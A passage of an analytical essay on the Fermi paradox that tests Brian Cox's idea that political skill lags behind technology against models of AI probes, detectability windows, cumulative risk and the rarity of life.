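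The inequality doesn't prove that every AI would send probes, because V is zero for an AI that places no value on the future. But Popov's argument requires nearly all AIs to stay at home, while Ivliev's requires only one old civilisation to have sent probes. That makes Ivliev's position much easier to defend, unless civilisations with AI are so rare that only a handful have ever existed.

The probes might also be hard to notice. Ivliev expects them to be small, hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and limit their own copying, because uncontrolled replication would endanger whoever started it. Ellery adds that we would struggle to tell a mined asteroid from a naturally altered one. He suggests looking on the Moon, where a probe could have built nuclear reactors from local material and left odd ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Nobody has searched thoroughly enough to rule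 out such probes.

If quiet machines are already here, we can learn very little from the Great Silence about whether civilisations destroy themselves. Ivliev doesn't think the machines are here. He finds it simpler to suppose that no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever ran self-sustaining industry in space with AI. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. He thinks something usually keeps civilisations from reaching it, which could be AI, bad government or the rarity of complex life. An AI disaster would therefore have to happen before that point to explain the silence, but his argument gives little reason to think that it does happen.

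### Silence without extinction

Garrett seems to have moved towards a different answer. In the University of Manchester's *Science or just fiction* (2026), a magazine interview from March, his favourite theory is that other civilisations exist but are too advanced for us to detect. He says it would be arrogant to expect our "stone age technology" to pick up something 10,000 years more advanced.

He put a version of this into a formula in July. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, replaces L with the time during which we, with our present instruments, could detect a civilisation. Let K stand for its level of technology, and suppose that K grows exponentially at a rate α per year. Below some level Kmin its signals are too weak to reach us. Above some level Kmax it uses methods that we don't know how to look for. The time it spends between the two is

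τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

Garrett assumes that Kmax is a million times Kmin. A million is about 20 doublings, so if technology doubles every five years, which is his figure for the early AI era, the window lasts about 100 years. If it doubles every 25 years, the window lasts 500 years, and if it doubles every year, only 20. The choice of a million matters much less than the doubling time. A range of a billion would take 30 doublings, which would lengthen the 100 years to 150.

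Earth is a partial example. From about 1930 to 1990, our radio output came mostly from a few powerful transmitters, the kind of source we usually search for. Since then we have switched to huge numbers of weak digital devices that spread their signals over many frequencies. A distant astronomer using our methods might conclude that we were in decline.

AI shortens the time a civilisation is detectable by speeding up every other technology, and the civilisation doesn't have to die out. If a new civilisation appears once a century and each is detectable for 100 years, we should expect about one detectable civilisation at a time. Garrett's 2024 paper gives the same number for an L of 100 years. Counting radio signals therefore can't show whether the earlier civilisations are all dead, as in that paper, or still flourishing, as they all could be in this model.

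K has no units and nobody has measured it, so the formula is best read as an illustration. Garrett lists several things that would lengthen the window, including automatic beacons that outlive their builders and civilisations that choose to stop advancing. He also recommends searching for the waste heat of very large structures, because the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, however advanced the machine is.

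The model also doesn't deal with probes. If 100 million civilisations had survived and grown far beyond us, the model would explain why we can't hear them, but not why none has visibly taken over the solar system.

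## Does the argument hold?

Cox has never set out the governance lag as a formal argument, but his remarks add up to one with four claims:

1. Technical power grows faster than political skill.
2. Once a civilisation has the power to destroy itself, only global cooperation can keep it safe.
3. Without that cooperation, it sooner or later destroys itself.
4. This happens to nearly every civilisation before it spreads to other stars.

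If all four are true, the galaxy would be silent even if life were common. We can learn something from human history about technology, cooperation and disaster on Earth, but much less about what happens to nearly every civilisation, which is what the argument needs to explain the silence.

### Does politics lag behind technology?

Cox's evidence in the Big Think talk is the Cuban missile crisis, the near-launches of the 1980s and climate change. The nuclear cases show danger, but they are mixed evidence that political institutions lag behind technology. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had set up a hotline and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The best-known alarm of the 1980s supports Cox better. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system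 reported American missiles that didn't exist, and much depended on the judgement of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who decided it was a false alarm.

We should also be careful about taking comfort from crises that ended well. If a crisis had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone looking back will find only crises that civilisation survived.

Political institutions have nevertheless caught up with nuclear weapons in some important ways. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, when a comprehensive test ban opened for signature. India, Pakistan and North Korea had carried out about ten more by 2025, even though the ban has never entered into force. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000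 in 1986 to about 12,000 at the start of 2025. That is still enough for a catastrophe, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and production of the listed chemicals has fallen by about 99%. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. But this was an easy case, because there were few manufacturers and the substitutes were affordable.

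Climate change is much harder, because whole economies run on fossil fuels. But Cox goes too far when he says we are "completely incapable of coming together" on it. Countries have made progress, though it has been slow and inadequate. The UN Environment Programme projected in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from projections of 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.

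AI is a current test of the argument. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, the EU's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models date from 2 August 2026, but a new regulation has postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. That is over six and a half years after the proposal. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, has a different complaint, arguing that the Act demands too much and that Brussels has only bought itself time. In the United States, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors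 by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Trump and President Xi of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement.

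Signs of a dangerous lag would include deadlines that keep slipping while the systems get stronger, companies that drop voluntary promises once they become expensive, and a serious accident that leads to no binding rules. The best evidence against one would be binding limits, with inspections, that take effect before anyone builds the systems they cover. AI rules have so far come after the systems, and the two leading countries have little in writing, so Cox seems right that there is a lag. But a lag is fatal only if the catastrophe comes before the response, and governments took 13 years to respond to the ozone warning and still acted in time.

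### Is global cooperation the only protection?

How much cooperation we need depends on the danger. The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts only about two people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Restraint between a few governments, along with some luck, has prevented nuclear war for eight decades without anything like a world government. One rich country might be able to deflect an asteroid alone.

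Engineered diseases are the opposite case, because a small group could release one even if every government agreed to ban them. Protection would then depend on policing, vaccines and fast detection as well as diplomacy. So Cox's claim that only global cooperation can save us is too strong for some dangers, while for others cooperation would not be enough. A weaker version, that cooperation makes most of these disasters less likely, is hard to dispute.

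### How a small yearly risk adds up

Even a tiny yearly risk becomes large if a civilisation has to run it for long enough. Sotos writes the chance that a civilisation is still there after y years as

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

where E is the number of people or groups able to end it, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The median lifetime is about 0.7 / (E × P). If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation, the yearly risk is one in 1,000 and the median lifetime is about 700 years.

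A million is not an absurd number. Sotos imagines a future in which hospitals routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer, and estimates that 200,000 hospitals might employ a million people with the necessary skills. More than 1.5 million people had already published scientific papers on genetic techniques in an eight-year period, though most of them couldn't build a dangerous virus.

This yearly risk amounts to a filter only if reaching the stars takes long enough. Cox suggests in the Big Think talk that it might take us 1,000, 10,000 or even 100,000 years. At a risk of one in 1,000 per year, 37% of civilisations would survive for 1,000 years, which is too many for the risk to be a filter. Only about one in 22,000 would survive for 10,000 years. Settling nearby planets would improve the odds, since Sotos treats each planet as a separate civilisation that would have to be destroyed by its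 own disaster.

The model's weakness is that it holds E and P constant, which assumes that politics never catches up. Any constant risk above zero will eventually destroy a civilisation. But if the yearly risk starts at one in 1,000 and halves every century as defences and institutions improve, the total risk over all future time adds up to about 0.14. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then e^(−0.14), or about 87%. Sotos doubts that defences could keep pace, because each new attack needs its own remedy and a civilisation has to deploy it in time. Whether Cox's optimism or his pessimism is justified depends largely on whether the yearly risk falls.

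A disaster also has to be permanent to act as the great filter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Where Are They?* (2008) that a civilisation on an older planet could have failed a thousand times and still reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* simulates ten possible futures for our civilisation over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. In seven of the ten, civilisation collapses in every run, and in one authoritarian future it collapses almost ten times on average. But it recovers each time, and even in the worst future it is active for 38% of the period. That would reduce the number of civilisations we could detect at any moment by a factor of less than three, which is far too little for a great filter.

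How fast a society uses up resources, and how much it recovers after a collapse, generally affected the results more than the risk of outside shocks did. However, these results depend on values the researchers assumed for each kind of government. The model also leaves out permanent extinction, so it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

### Would it happen nearly everywhere?

Bostrom says a technology can act as the great filter only if virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover it and the discovery almost always leads to a disaster that destroys them or permanently ruins their prospects.

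The discovery condition is plausible for Cox's dangers, because physics is the same everywhere. Sotos makes a similar case for biotechnology, arguing that any species that evolved will have hereditary diseases and will want to learn to cure them. The claim that the discovery is almost always fatal is much harder to believe.

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reach our stage and each has a 1% chance of surviving. We should expect ten survivors, and the chance that there are none is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. For an even chance of silence, each civilisation's chance of survival, s, has to satisfy

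(1 − s)^1000 = 0.5

which gives an s of about 0.07%. So the failure rate has to be at least 99.93%. With more civilisations the requirement becomes stricter in proportion. For the 100 million that Garrett's figures imply over the life of the galaxy, s would have to be about seven in a billion.

We have seen this political failing in only one species, but Cox thinks it might be "almost a law of nature". He doesn't say why, but the philosopher Kent Peacock offers a possible reason in *Fermi and Lotka* (2018). Many kinds of organisms foul their surroundings or outgrow their food supply, so self-destructive habits are unlikely to be unique to humans.

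That probably makes political failure common, but it doesn't establish a rate of 99.93%. Species could differ in how many rival states they form, how long their leaders live or how readily they trust strangers. One that evolved on a single small continent might have united before it split the atom. Luck would also differ, even between species with identical politics. Bostrom rejects asteroids as the filter because some civilisations would escape them by luck, and I see no reason why the same wouldn't apply to false alarms and missile crises.

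Peacock agrees that no known danger is lethal enough alone, and suggests that the filter is the combined effect of many. He uses Lotka's law, a rule from the study of scientific publishing, to estimate that the share of species that survive n threats falls roughly as 0.6/n². That is too slow to explain the filter. About 0.006% would survive 100 threats, leaving 600,000 survivors if each of Cox's 10 billion Earth-like worlds produced a candidate. Independent threats would eliminate more species, since 20 of them with even odds would leave only one survivor in a million. But political failure would then be one cause among many, rather than the explanation Cox suggested.

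Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use the lack of detected alien civilisations to limit how long civilisations last. They assume a million habitable Earth-like planets, each of which produces one technological civilisation in about 5 billion years. The number that exist at once is then the average lifespan of a civilisation in years divided by 5,000, so if ours is the only one now, that lifespan is at most about 5,000 years. They stress that this is an upper limit, not a prediction, and it depends on their assumption that every such planet produces a civilisation. If only one in 1,000 does, the limit rises to 5 million years, so we can't conclude from the lack of detections that civilisations are short-lived unless we already know that they arise often.

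Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, ask whether we should have heard from anyone in the 65 years we have been able to listen. They model planets within 500 light-years that progress from no life to primitive life, intelligence and a space age, and can also fall back to earlier stages. Across a wide range of settings, the median chance of contact is under 42%, and it is under 6% if planets typically take as long as Earth did to progress. Radio silence is therefore unsurprising. But they assume fairly short space ages, averaging at most 10,000 years, and leave out self-replicating probes.

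### What if life is rare?

If life is rare, the galaxy could be empty without every civilisation failing in the same way. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that we know so little about how life begins that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us, whether or not a filter lies ahead.

They explain this with a simple example. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and an empty one would be practically impossible. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the average is still 100, but the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. This happens because a few low factors can make the product tiny, while a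 few very crowded galaxies keep the average up.

Sandberg and his colleagues then do the same with the Drake equation. They get an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that we are alone. Taking the silence into account raises that chance to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which evidence they use. Failed radio searches barely raise it, while the absence of any settlement of the galaxy raises it a great deal.

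The silence also lowers their median estimate of fl, the fraction of suitable planets where life appears, by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it lowers the median for L by a factor of about two at most. Our estimates of fl are so uncertain that a very low value is easy to accept, which makes it the easier explanation for the silence. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. This is probably the most serious objection to using the governance lag as an explanation, though it depends on our ignorance about the origin of life. If biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven powers of ten, the conclusion could change.

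In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) object that this calculation ignores the one civilisation we know about. They exclude settings in which even one civilisation in the observable universe would be very unlikely. In their version, the chance that we are alone in the universe drops from 26% to 2.4%, but the chance that we are alone in the galaxy drops only from 48% to 32%. Cox's guess concerns the galaxy, so it remains quite plausible. Other researchers deny that our existence counts as evidence, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where life had arisen.

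The biological case for rarity is also disputed. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that humans appeared so late in Earth's habitable lifetime because our evolution required one or more very improbable steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no such steps. Complex life may have evolved fairly predictably once the environment allowed it, for instance after enough oxygen had built up.

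They also question whether an event that seems to have happened only once was really unique. The ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting structures by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago, and only three such species are known. If they had died out long ago, we would probably not know about them. Early competitors of the eukaryotic cell could also have died out without our knowing, or the first successful lineage could have kept others from evolving. These possibilities weaken one of Cox's main reasons for thinking complex life is rare.

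Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved Carter's model, and their alternative leaves Cox's point about stability intact. If the right conditions take billions of years to develop, a planet still has to remain habitable throughout. If intelligent life were common, a filter ahead of us would be more likely, but the cause could be something other than politics.

If complex life is so rare that we are the only civilisation, the galaxy would be silent whether politics usually keeps up with technology or never does, so the silence would not be evidence about our politics. Technology that outpaces politics could still kill us, but the evidence for that would have to come from cases on Earth, such as the Cuban missile crisis, the Petrov incident and the regulation of AI.

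### Can politics catch up?

In the podcast that Breaking Banks rebroadcast, Cox responds to pessimism by arguing that our obstacles are political, not physical. He says we could do nothing about an enormous comet heading for Earth from the outer solar system, but he sees no danger of that kind at the moment. The dangers he does see come from how people deal with one another, so he thinks people can solve them. He also hopes that shared problems, such as managing traffic in orbit, will force countries to cooperate.

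The absence of a physical obstacle shows that a solution is possible, but not that we will find it in time. Cox's hope is also hard to reconcile with the governance lag as an explanation for the silence. If humans can solve these problems, some other civilisations should have solved them too, and even one in 1,000 could be enough to fill the galaxy. But if failure is almost a law of nature, we have little reason to expect to be the exception. The rare-life answer avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require civilisations to fail. Cox admits that his optimism may be naive, and that an expert on history and politics might tell him these problems are "more complicated than quantum mechanics".
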